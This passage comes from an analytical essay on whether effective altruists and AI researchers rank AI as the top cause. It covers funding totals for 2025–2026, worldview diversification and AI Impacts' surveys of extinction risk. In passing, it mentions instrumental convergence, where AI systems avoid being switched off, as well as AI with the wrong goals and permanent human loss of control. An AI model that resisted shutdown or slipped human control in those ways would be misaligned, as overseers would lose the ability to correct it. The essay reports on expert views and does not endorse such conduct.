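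In August 2024, CEA said it would keep a "principles-first" approach, promoting the movement's way of choosing causes rather than one particular cause. *Building sustainable momentum*, a progress report on CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, describes this as the new chief executive's first major strategic decision. The policy was a deliberate choice, since the board had been open to other directions while it was looking for a chief executive. Most of the CEA staff who answered the 2023 poll considered AI a top priority, so the policy doesn't show that staff are neutral about causes.

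A principles-first approach can even rest on concern about AI. The EA Forum page lists a September 2025 post by Arden Koehler called *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*. Donors who put AI first and accept that argument might give money to the movement's general institutions for that reason, and a survey or budget that listed movement building separately would not show the connection.

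MacAskill made a related proposal in his October 2025 essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He wanted the movement to take on the task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well, and to look far beyond the usual work on AI safety. His examples included the character that companies give their AI systems, the welfare and rights of digital minds, the use of AI to seize power, and the governance of space. He rejected the ideas that the movement should fade away as AI safety takes over or retreat to its older causes.

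The proposal would make advanced AI central to the movement, with AI safety as only one part of the agenda. It would also complicate future surveys, because someone who works on the welfare of digital minds might say they put AI first if asked about AI in general, but not if asked about AI *risk*.

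## What does the distribution of money show?

Funders actually have to divide a budget, which survey respondents do only hypothetically. The most complete recent count of funders' giving is *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), from Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. The report covers more than 70 organisations that evaluate such charities or raise money for them. Moore estimates that these organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. About half went to global health and about 30% to global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI.

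By this count AI isn't the movement's largest cause, since even the wider heading comes well behind global health. But half of the money came from Coefficient Giving, and about half of the rest from GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective health programmes in poor countries. Converting Moore's rounded percentages into dollars gives roughly this picture for 2025, in millions:

| | Coefficient | GiveWell | Everyone else | Total | Share |
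|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 350 | 490 | 200 | 1,040 | 52% |
| Catastrophic risks | 500 | 0 | 100 | 600 | 30% |
| Animal welfare | 100 | 0 | 50 | 150 | 8% |
| Climate and other | 50 | 0 | 150 | 200 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 490 | 500 | 1,990 | 100% |

GiveWell's column leaves out what Coefficient gave through it, so the table doesn't count that money twice.

Coefficient supplied about five of every six dollars for catastrophic risks. Excluding its money, these risks would get 10% of the total and global health 70%. Excluding only GiveWell's money, catastrophic risks would come first, with 40% to global health's 37%. Coefficient could also have put catastrophic risks first by moving about $220 million of its own budget to them from global health.

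Most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), other donors provided a little over $200 million of the about $1 billion it directed in 2025. Tuna and Moskovitz therefore account for roughly 40% of all the money in the table. Moore very roughly estimates that 86,000 people gave through the organisations he covers. Using the total to measure what effective altruists believe would therefore give one household's views about two fifths of the weight.

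A falling share can also look like a loss of interest when the dollar amount has barely changed. Givers other than Coefficient gave about $110 million to catastrophic risks in 2024 and $100 million in 2025, a difference well within the rounding. That was about 20% of their giving in 2024 but 10% in 2025, because their total nearly doubled and most of the increase went to global health through GiveWell.

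### How much goes to AI

Two sources give figures for Coefficient's spending on AI alone. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that also funds projects itself, counts $409 million in 2025. That total includes $324 million from Coefficient's fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks generally, some of which may have gone to other risks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building the field, and a separate $65 million for biosecurity. AI therefore received between 35% and 41% of Coefficient's giving. Global health received about 35%, so even the movement's largest funder of AI safety gave the two causes similar amounts in 2025.

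The Survival and Flourishing Fund leans much further towards AI. It recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, and an outside tally of the recipients puts AI's share at about 86% and biosecurity's at 7%. Some recipients work on both, so AI's true share could be between 82% and 89%.

Based on these figures, AI's share of the $2 billion is roughly 19% to 25%. The low end is $380 million, which combines the lower estimate for Coefficient with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI grants. The high end is about $510 million, which uses the higher estimate for Coefficient and counts everything others gave to catastrophic risks as if it were for AI. Members chose 23% for AI in the EA Survey team's supplementary survey, which is within this range, although they would have given global health far less than it gets and animals far more.

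### Conflicting forecasts for 2026

In a March 2026 letter, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported that technical AI safety grants had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. He also warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" in 2026. Coefficient's staff could either expand groups it already funded or help found new ones. Founding a group takes far more work per dollar at first, but the new group can absorb more money later, and Berger preferred long-term growth if he had to choose.

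Manifund nevertheless expects Coefficient to give $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about two and a half times its 2025 figure. The forecasts differ mainly because Berger wrote first. By May, Coefficient's AI team expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for job applicants. In September, Coefficient said it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI over the year. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

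Coefficient had sped up its approvals in the meantime. A typical grant now needs active agreement from one person besides the staff member investigating it. A $10 million grant to help a mathematician set up an AI safety institute went through 12 days after the first conversation. But not all of the money will reach recipients in 2026, because some commitments cover several years, such as more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood and $68 million over three for Epoch AI.

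Coefficient's spending on global health has risen just as abruptly. In December 2025 it set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and in July 2026 it raised the figure to $1 billion. Its commitments to AI and to GiveWell are therefore about the same size this year, and it funds other health programmes too.

Which cause ranks first in funding in 2026 may depend on whether one counts GiveWell's money when donors promise it or when GiveWell grants it. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), its total grants this year are likely to approach or exceed $1 billion. If its other donors give as much as in 2025, it will take in about $1.5 billion. Counting grants instead of promises would then shift up to half a billion dollars from 2026 to a later year.

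### What the totals leave out

Coefficient's public grant lists badly understate its 2026 AI spending. On 1 November, Manifund found about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds it uses to estimate that spending, less than Coefficient says it committed to AI in August. The lists omitted the Redwood grant and Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. Totals for past years also change. The 2025 figure for the general catastrophic risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

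Other databases have these gaps too. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) covers only funders that publish their grants. Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety funding (2026), fills some of the gaps with Manifund's own guesses and relies mostly on AI to label grants by cause. It estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which publishes little, has given $47 million in total, but itemises only 9% of that. Moore also used an AI model to help sort money into causes, and calls the result rough.

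Moore's total also excludes a lot of money. He counts a donation only if it passed through one of the organisations' own accounts and went to a recipient that an impact-focused evaluator had recommended or funded. Founders Pledge moved about $300 million in 2025, of which $180 million qualifies. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises donors who then make the gifts themselves, so it appears with about $30 million, although Manifund puts its AI safety giving alone at $60 million. Two other AI funders gave Moore no figures, but Manifund estimates that Macroscopic spent about $30 million on AI safety and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund about $15 million.

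Adding this missing $75 million would raise the share of funding for catastrophic risks from 10% to about 16% among funders other than Coefficient. Moore's method therefore understates these funders' support for AI, but even after the correction, they gave far more to global health.

Double counting makes totals too high. If Coefficient gives money to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, and BlueDot passes some of it on as grants, the same dollars can appear under both names. Manifund thinks this doesn't change the overall distribution much. Funders with different names may also share a donor, which is a harder problem. Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's main donors, is now paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, so the fund's choices are less independent of Coefficient's main donors than they appear from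 a list of funders.

There is also no agreed list of effective altruist funders. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* puts the Gates Foundation's annual grants at about 8.5 times Coefficient's. Including Gates would multiply the movement's total by about five and cut the share for catastrophic risks to about 6%. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. Counting that as the movement's money would raise AI's share, but neither foundation's grants show what effective altruists think.

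Some money is difficult to classify even when its recipient is known. Coefficient has begun investing in for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity. By default, it gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its AI policy funding free of financial interests. The charity says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. A database of recipients would record a large gift for malaria nets, but Coefficient would have chosen the investment for the company's work on AI or pandemics.

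### A decline that disappeared

People have also misread the longer record. *Historical EA funding data* (2022) found $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. The downloadable file kept just one label per grant and listed an AI grant of more than $13 million only as "Longtermism". One reader who went through the raw data therefore concluded that Open Philanthropy had given AI only $1.8 million by that point in 2022.

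Another Forum user updated the series in November 2025. The first version showed the movement's giving declining steadily since 2022, with AI apparently displacing global health. The user had estimated GiveWell's 2025 grants by doubling those published for the first half of the year. Commenters replied that GiveWell expected to grant about $350 million, $155 million more than the estimate. They also pointed out that several funders were missing, and that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

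With the extra data, the overall decline disappeared and GiveWell's giving held steady. The author withdrew some of the original observations but warned that the new figures were much less comparable with earlier years. Moore's later figures differ even more from the first version, with the movement's total up by about 60% in 2025 and GiveWell's more than doubling.

The first version had understated giving to both global health and catastrophic risks, so it wasn't simply biased towards one cause. It wrongly treated a gap in publication as a fall in giving, and such gaps are always most likely in the most recent year of a series.

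### What spending reveals about belief

Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices. If tea and coffee cost the same and someone always buys tea, that person presumably prefers tea, whatever they say in a survey. By the same "revealed preference" reasoning, the cause that a funder gives the most money to is the one it really puts first. This argument has some appeal, because a funder gives up nothing by answering a survey. But it assumes that the funder wants only one thing and could spend money on any cause equally easily.

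Coefficient's $1 billion for GiveWell met neither condition. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the main reason for the increase was that Coefficient expects Good Ventures and others to have much more to give in future. It wants to fund the best opportunities now and help charities grow enough to use the later money. GiveWell was also an easy way to spend more quickly, because health programmes are easier to expand than research or advocacy and Coefficient could leave the choice of grants to GiveWell.

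A secondary reason for the increase in global health funding was AI. Coefficient thinks that transformative AI, if managed safely, could make the world so much richer that global health needs less help from donors. A donor who expects this soon should spend a fixed health budget earlier. Part of the increase therefore comes from taking AI more seriously, though someone looking only at the totals would take it as evidence that Coefficient takes AI less seriously.

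Grants from different donors also affect each other. A commenter on *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026) suggested that GiveWell's other donors could give elsewhere that year, because Coefficient was covering most or all of GiveWell's expected grants. Another replied that GiveWell could make more grants if it received more money. If the first commenter were right and those donors moved their money to AI, they would be doing so because of Coefficient's grant, without having changed their minds about how important each cause was.

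### Splitting a budget among moral outlooks

Coefficient also deliberately divides its money among outlooks that would rank causes differently, a policy it calls worldview diversification. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) uses the moral importance of chickens as an example. Some people think chickens hardly matter compared with humans, and others think they matter at least 1–10% as much. If there are enough chickens, the second view can make farm animal welfare look far better than anything a donor could do for people.

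*OpenPhil's update on cause prioritization*, from 2018, describes a plan for separate budgets for outlooks such as longtermism, a view focused on humans in the near term, and another that also gives animals significant weight. Comparing all options in one unit and funding whatever scored highest would probably have put all the funder's resources behind a single worldview. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still generally divides money according to how credible it finds each outlook overall, and accepts that the result won't be the best possible by any single standard.

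Suppose a funder finds two outlooks equally credible. Under the first, only people alive today count, and AI and malaria grants each do one unit of good per dollar. Under the second, future generations count too, and AI grants do 1,000 units per dollar while malaria grants still do one. Averaging the two gives 500.5 units per dollar for AI and one for malaria, so a funder who used a single scale would give everything to AI. A funder who diversifies would allocate half the budget according to each outlook. The second outlook's half would go to AI, and the first's might all go to malaria. This equal split reflects equal confidence in the two outlooks, so it gives the revealed-preference argument almost no evidence of how much good the funder expects AI grants to do.

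In its 2018 plan, Open Philanthropy expected to put about 10% of its capital into "straightforward charity", which for the near future meant GiveWell's recommendations. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), the original allocation for this year would also have been a little over 10% of its giving. Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the global health and wellbeing work, explained that decision but disagreed about the reasons. Berger saw some extra value in diversification, while Reid thought comparing returns already accounted for its benefits. Because people can support the same grant for different reasons, outsiders can't expect to infer those reasons from its size.

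### Why a small share can go with a high priority

Another aim in Berger's letter is for an extra dollar to do about the same amount of good in any of Coefficient's funds. If one fund offers more, money should move there until its best remaining opportunities are no better than the others'. A funder that achieved this perfectly would have no top priority for its next dollar, even if its budgets were very unequal. Coefficient compares returns within causes but only "sometimes" between them, so it doesn't fully achieve this.

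How large each budget becomes under this rule depends on how quickly returns fall as spending grows. In this invented example, the numbers are units of good per dollar:

| | First $100 million | Second $100 million | Everything after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Global health | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a funder with $1 billion has put $100 million into AI and is about to spend the rest on health. AI has only 10% of the budget, but the next dollar would do more good there, 4 units against 3 for health. After another $100 million, everything left should go to health. AI ends up with 20% of the budget, even though its first $100 million does more good than anything else the funder can buy. The claim that the next dollar does more good in AI is therefore true when AI has 10% of the budget but no longer true at 20%.

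Real returns on health spending also fall. GiveWell used to fund programmes only if it estimated they were at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, but lowered the threshold to 6 times this year as it expected more money. Coefficient halved its standard for global health and wellbeing grants, so a dollar must now do at least as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, down from about $2,000. But Coefficient thinks returns fall more slowly for GiveWell than for its own grants, which makes GiveWell's share especially sensitive to how much money there is to spend.

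The tightest limit on AI grantmaking has been staff. In a hiring appeal in May, Coefficient Giving said that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without enough grantmakers, millions would sit unspent for another year. In September it still said that staff time was the main thing holding it back. Money left unspent for this reason doesn't show doubt about AI. By Manifund's count, 43 of the 119 Coefficient staff who work on grants (36%) are on AI teams. This is about the same as AI's share of Coefficient's money in 2025, but it is a better sign of where Coefficient is putting its scarcest resource.

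A commenter who had sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found the shortage puzzling and named five AI safety organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. Coefficient's AI team replied that a good group may still have a funding gap for several reasons: it may be looking for other donors, its extra spending may do some good but less than Coefficient requires, Coefficient may have funded it too recently to look again, or it may be waiting in Coefficient's queue. Only the second reason concerns how much good more money would do. In the other cases, an organisation can be short of money even though its largest funder believes more would do a lot of good.

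Coefficient's spending shows that it considers AI safety worth funding, but not the only thing worth funding, since it gave GiveWell the billion it could have saved for later AI grants. The steep rise in its AI spending since 2024 also fits what its leaders say they believe. Berger, who worked mostly on global health and wellbeing before becoming chief executive, writes that he was at first sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that he now sees continued rapid progress as the most likely course. His account is better evidence of a change of mind than the spending totals, which could also have risen just because there were better AI projects to fund.

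### Money from AI companies' staff

The balance may shift again if people who have become rich from AI companies start giving on a large scale. Moore thinks this "third wave" could be the largest expansion in funding the movement has seen. Many of these people were giving to effective charities before they had much money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged 10% of his income as a student, and others have donated through GiveWell for years. But Moore is unsure whether or when the money will arrive, and how far the donors will follow effective altruist principles.

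Coefficient Giving is planning for future global health and wellbeing funding without counting on it. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) treats that funding as the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of some volatile assets, the share of that value that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that goes to health and wellbeing. Multiplying them makes the total even more uncertain. With invented figures, $100 billion in assets, 10% given away and 30% of that for health and wellbeing would yield $3 billion. If each number were half as large, the yield would be $375 million.

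Some people who made their money from AI will surely give it to AI safety. Coefficient's AI team says in its hiring appeal that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. But Moore also mentions donors working with organisations like Coefficient on animal welfare and biosecurity.

Suppose new donors add $1 billion a year to the 2025 total. If they gave it all to catastrophic risks, that category's share of the movement's money would rise from 30% to about 53%. If they divided it the way donors other than Coefficient did in 2025, the share would fall to about 23%. Either way, the distribution would change a lot even if no existing member changed their mind about AI.

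## Do AI researchers agree that AI is an existential priority?

Most AI researchers have no connection with effective altruism, so their agreement would count for more than agreement within the movement. The best evidence of their views comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It released its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024.

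| Survey | Respondents | Median probability of extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Year by which human-level AI is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

Human-level AI here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports the 2016 and 2022 medians, which are estimates of the chance that the long-run effect of such AI will be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The later two medians come from a more direct question about the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them, so the 10% isn't an estimate of the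 chance that everyone dies.

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so a small shift in answers can change the median a lot. If 48% of respondents say 10% or more one year and 52% do the next, and nobody answers between 5% and 10%, the median goes from 5% to 10% even though few answers have changed.

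Opinions also vary widely. In 2024 a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or lower, and about a quarter put it at 25% or higher. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response, which is to reduce the risk a great deal. That is a fair point about whether to act, but it helps less with choosing between causes, because someone who puts the risk at 25% has, other things equal, 25 times as much reason to work on AI as someone who puts it at 1%.

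Researchers can give high estimates of the risk and still be optimistic about AI overall. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

### Who answers the surveys

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues the year before. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, 2,052 (10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples.

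The response rate had been 15% in 2023, which critics already thought was too low. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion on the EA Forum, they worried that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk hadn't responded. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked how much difference this could make. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar outcome. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, the true figure would be only about 20%. In 2024 the figure was 51%, and the same bias would reduce it to about 26%.

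AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the bias is probably much smaller than this. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people wouldn't have known that the survey covered extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few people left when they saw the questions about risk. AI Impacts also found the same 5% median among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

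These checks make it unlikely that strongly worried respondents produced the 5% median. They are weaker evidence on the share of respondents who gave 10% or more, since that share can differ widely between two groups with the same median. The checks also come from the 2023 survey, and the response rate has since fallen by a third.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a heavily self-selected group, people who came to an event about AI risk at Harvard. Before the event began, their average answer to an adapted version of AI Impacts' question was 50.5%. Changes to the question and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the gap between this figure and AI Impacts' result, but most of it is probably due to the group already being more worried about AI risk.

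Another complaint is about who runs the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the 2023 results alongside effective altruism's growing interest in AI, which critics say distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts acknowledges its links with the AI safety community, but says that invitations with different logos and affiliations get similar response rates. It also spends about $100,000 paying respondents, which would make little sense if it wanted a biased sample.

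### How much the wording matters

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median probability given was 5% for AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment, 5% for this happening within the next 100 years, and 10% for it happening because humans couldn't control advanced AI.

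The question about losing control of AI drew higher estimates, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups held very different views. Perhaps the mention of control gave people a concrete story to imagine that seemed more plausible than the outcome alone. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

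Wording makes an even bigger difference to forecasts of when AI will arrive. Respondents to the 2024 survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but a 50% chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2098. Jobs consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why the two dates should be 56 years apart. In the 2023 survey, the gap was 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats that 69-year gap as a sign of how strongly framing affects expert surveys.

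A separate team, Zhang and colleagues, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and got a lower figure. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2% for outcomes on the scale of human extinction. The difference between 2% and 10% may partly reflect a real change in researchers' views since 2019, when far fewer people had used a capable chatbot, but it also means that skeptics and worried people can each cite a reputable survey to support their view.

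### Do researchers want AI risk to have priority?

AI Impacts also asks whether society should prioritize AI safety research more or less than it does now. In 2024, 72% of respondents said "more" or "much more". This is the survey's strongest agreement on any question related to priorities, and it is just short of a 75% supermajority.

Like the next-dollar claim, the question is about whether to do more than at present. But answering it doesn't require choosing anything to cut, so an AI researcher who wants more safety research may still think the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

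Nor does wanting more safety research have to mean worrying about extinction. AI Impacts asked which scenarios deserve substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years:

| Scenario | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools such as engineered viruses; authoritarian control of populations; growing inequality | 69–72% |
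| Powerful AI with the wrong goals | 46% |
| AI causing a catastrophe | 43% |

Researchers who are more concerned about deepfakes than extinction don't necessarily think deepfakes are worse. People can reasonably be more concerned about a harm that is already happening than about a much greater one that probably won't happen. Effective altruists often multiply the probability of an outcome by how bad it would be, and on that reasoning a 10% chance of extinction outweighs almost anything. Researchers either don't reason this way or don't take their own probabilities quite so literally.

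Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question. This is apparently the survey that O'Donovan and colleagues led from University College London in 2025. Because it asked people to single out one worry, it measures priorities more directly than AI Impacts' probability estimates do. However, only 4% of the people contacted responded, and AI Impacts, which has a rival survey, says that about 20% of completed questionnaires were left out of the analysis. Even if the true figure were five times as high, existential risk would be the main concern of only 15% of researchers.

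Researchers agree much less about slowing AI down than about safety research. When AI Impacts asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than now, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Support for "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9% in a year.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a newer poll, which the news site Cybernews ran online with 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. This may be a further shift, but it could easily be the same level of support that AI Impacts found, because the questions differ and the margin of error for 103 people would be about ten points even in a random sample. Most of those polled thought the main dangers came from how people use AI.

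In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about arguments for and against taking existential risk from AI seriously. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The experts tended to fall into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

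Only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. This is one of the main arguments for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. That would take an experiment that gave the arguments to a random half of a group and then measured everyone's views.

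### What a signed statement can show

Many people learn what AI researchers think from open letters rather than surveys. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

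The statement can't be evidence for putting AI first, because the world can have many global priorities. Someone who thinks pandemics are twice as dangerous as AI could sign it without hesitation, and so could someone who thinks malaria deserves more money than either. The broad wording presumably helped to attract signatures.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* had over 1,250 signatories, including researchers and executives at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* describes it as begging the US government to slow AI down. The passages it quotes are more cautious, saying that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world doesn't yet have the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Someone could want that option without wanting to use it yet. The quoted passages also don't compare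 AI with any other cause.

Nobody knows how many researchers saw either statement and chose not to sign, so the signature counts can't show what share of researchers agree. If all 1,250 signatories of the 2026 letter had been among the nearly 20,000 people AI Impacts emailed, they would have made up about 6% of that group. The other 94% would not necessarily be opponents, since some may never have seen the letter, and others may have agreed with it but disliked a phrase or worried about their employer's reaction.

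Signatures are better evidence against the claim that nobody serious is worried. A few names can be enough to refute it, depending on whose they are. Employees who publicly say that their own industry may need to slow down also risk more than people who answer an anonymous survey.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a group that AI Impacts' sample tends to miss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a risk he considers absurdly high. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but they can't show whether most are, because Palisade admits that it found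 people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

### How the International AI Safety Report describes disagreement

Governments have tried another way to establish what experts agree on. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) led the writing, Bengio chaired the project, and more than 100 experts contributed. The report covers the effects of AI on jobs, human autonomy and the environment as well as malfunctions and malicious use.

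The second International AI Safety Report describes "a high degree of convergence" on its core findings, but acknowledges that experts still disagree on some questions. It finds that AI systems match or outperform experts on some tests relevant to biological weapons, and that criminals and state-backed groups are using AI in cyberattacks. These findings concern systems that people can already test and attacks they can investigate. The report calls the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

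Experts can therefore accept the same evidence about current systems and still disagree widely about the risk of extinction, which depends mostly on systems that don't exist yet. The nominations probably brought in a wider range of views than a petition would. But the report is a review of evidence, not a poll, so it doesn't show what share of experts hold each view. It also doesn't cover whether AI matters more than poverty or animal welfare.

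### Who is an expert?

Skeptics doubt that AI researchers' opinions on extinction deserve much weight. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't necessarily help someone forecast a catastrophe that has never happened. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that predictions of doom are too vague to test.

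Many of the scenarios also depend on fields outside machine learning, and most machine-learning researchers have no training in such fields. In one common scenario, an AI system designs a virus that kills everyone. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks this would probably fail, because making a working virus requires getting the order, temperature and environment right at every step. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has called a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also says that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

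The survey's own results also support the skeptics. Respondents' forecasts changed by decades depending on the wording of the question, and many respondents had barely thought about the subject. AI Impacts shows that people who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, which makes the sample look less biased but the respondents less expert.

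AI Impacts accepts much of this. The researchers who ran the 2023 survey warned that such predictions aren't a reliable guide to the truth, as Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported. They argue that the answers are useful anyway. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been reassuring if true, but the surveys show that it's false. Governments also have to guess, because deciding not to regulate AI is a bet that the risk is small. It seems better to consult thousands of relatively well-informed people than to rely on the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. That is a good reason to investigate the risk, but a probability for AI alone can't show how it ranks against other causes.

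Surveying people who know more about risk creates a different problem, because people who choose a career in AI risk usually thought it was important to begin with. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, some of them through referrals and a public form for volunteers. To qualify, they needed a record of relevant research or at least two years in a suitable role, for example at an AI lab, in government or at a policy think tank. These experts often know things about risk that machine-learning authors don't, but their level of concern may partly reflect who chooses to enter the field.

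Comparing causes also requires knowing things like what it costs to prevent a death from malaria, and judging how much future people matter. AI researchers have no special authority on either. They probably know more than most people about whether safety research is likely to work, which is the weakest part of 80,000 Hours' case for AI. A survey could make better use of this knowledge by asking how much the risk would fall if spending on safety research doubled.

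## Do people who compare existential risks rank AI first?

A survey that covers only AI can't show whether people consider it the largest existential risk. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 10% from AI and 20% from a pandemic, while another puts it at 1% from AI and 0.1% from a pandemic. The first person's estimate for AI is ten times higher, but only the second person thinks AI is the bigger danger. A proper test would have each person estimate the risk from several hazards, using the same definition of disaster and the same time period.

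People at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford took an early survey in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report that superintelligent AI tied for first as a cause of human extinction before 2100 with weapons made using molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. The median estimate was 5% for each, 4% for all wars together, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war.

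AI ranked much lower for smaller disasters. The median chance that it would kill at least a billion people was 5%, compared with 10% each for nuclear war and an engineered pandemic. The median chance that AI would cause human extinction was also 5%, so respondents may have thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results with a grain of salt, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

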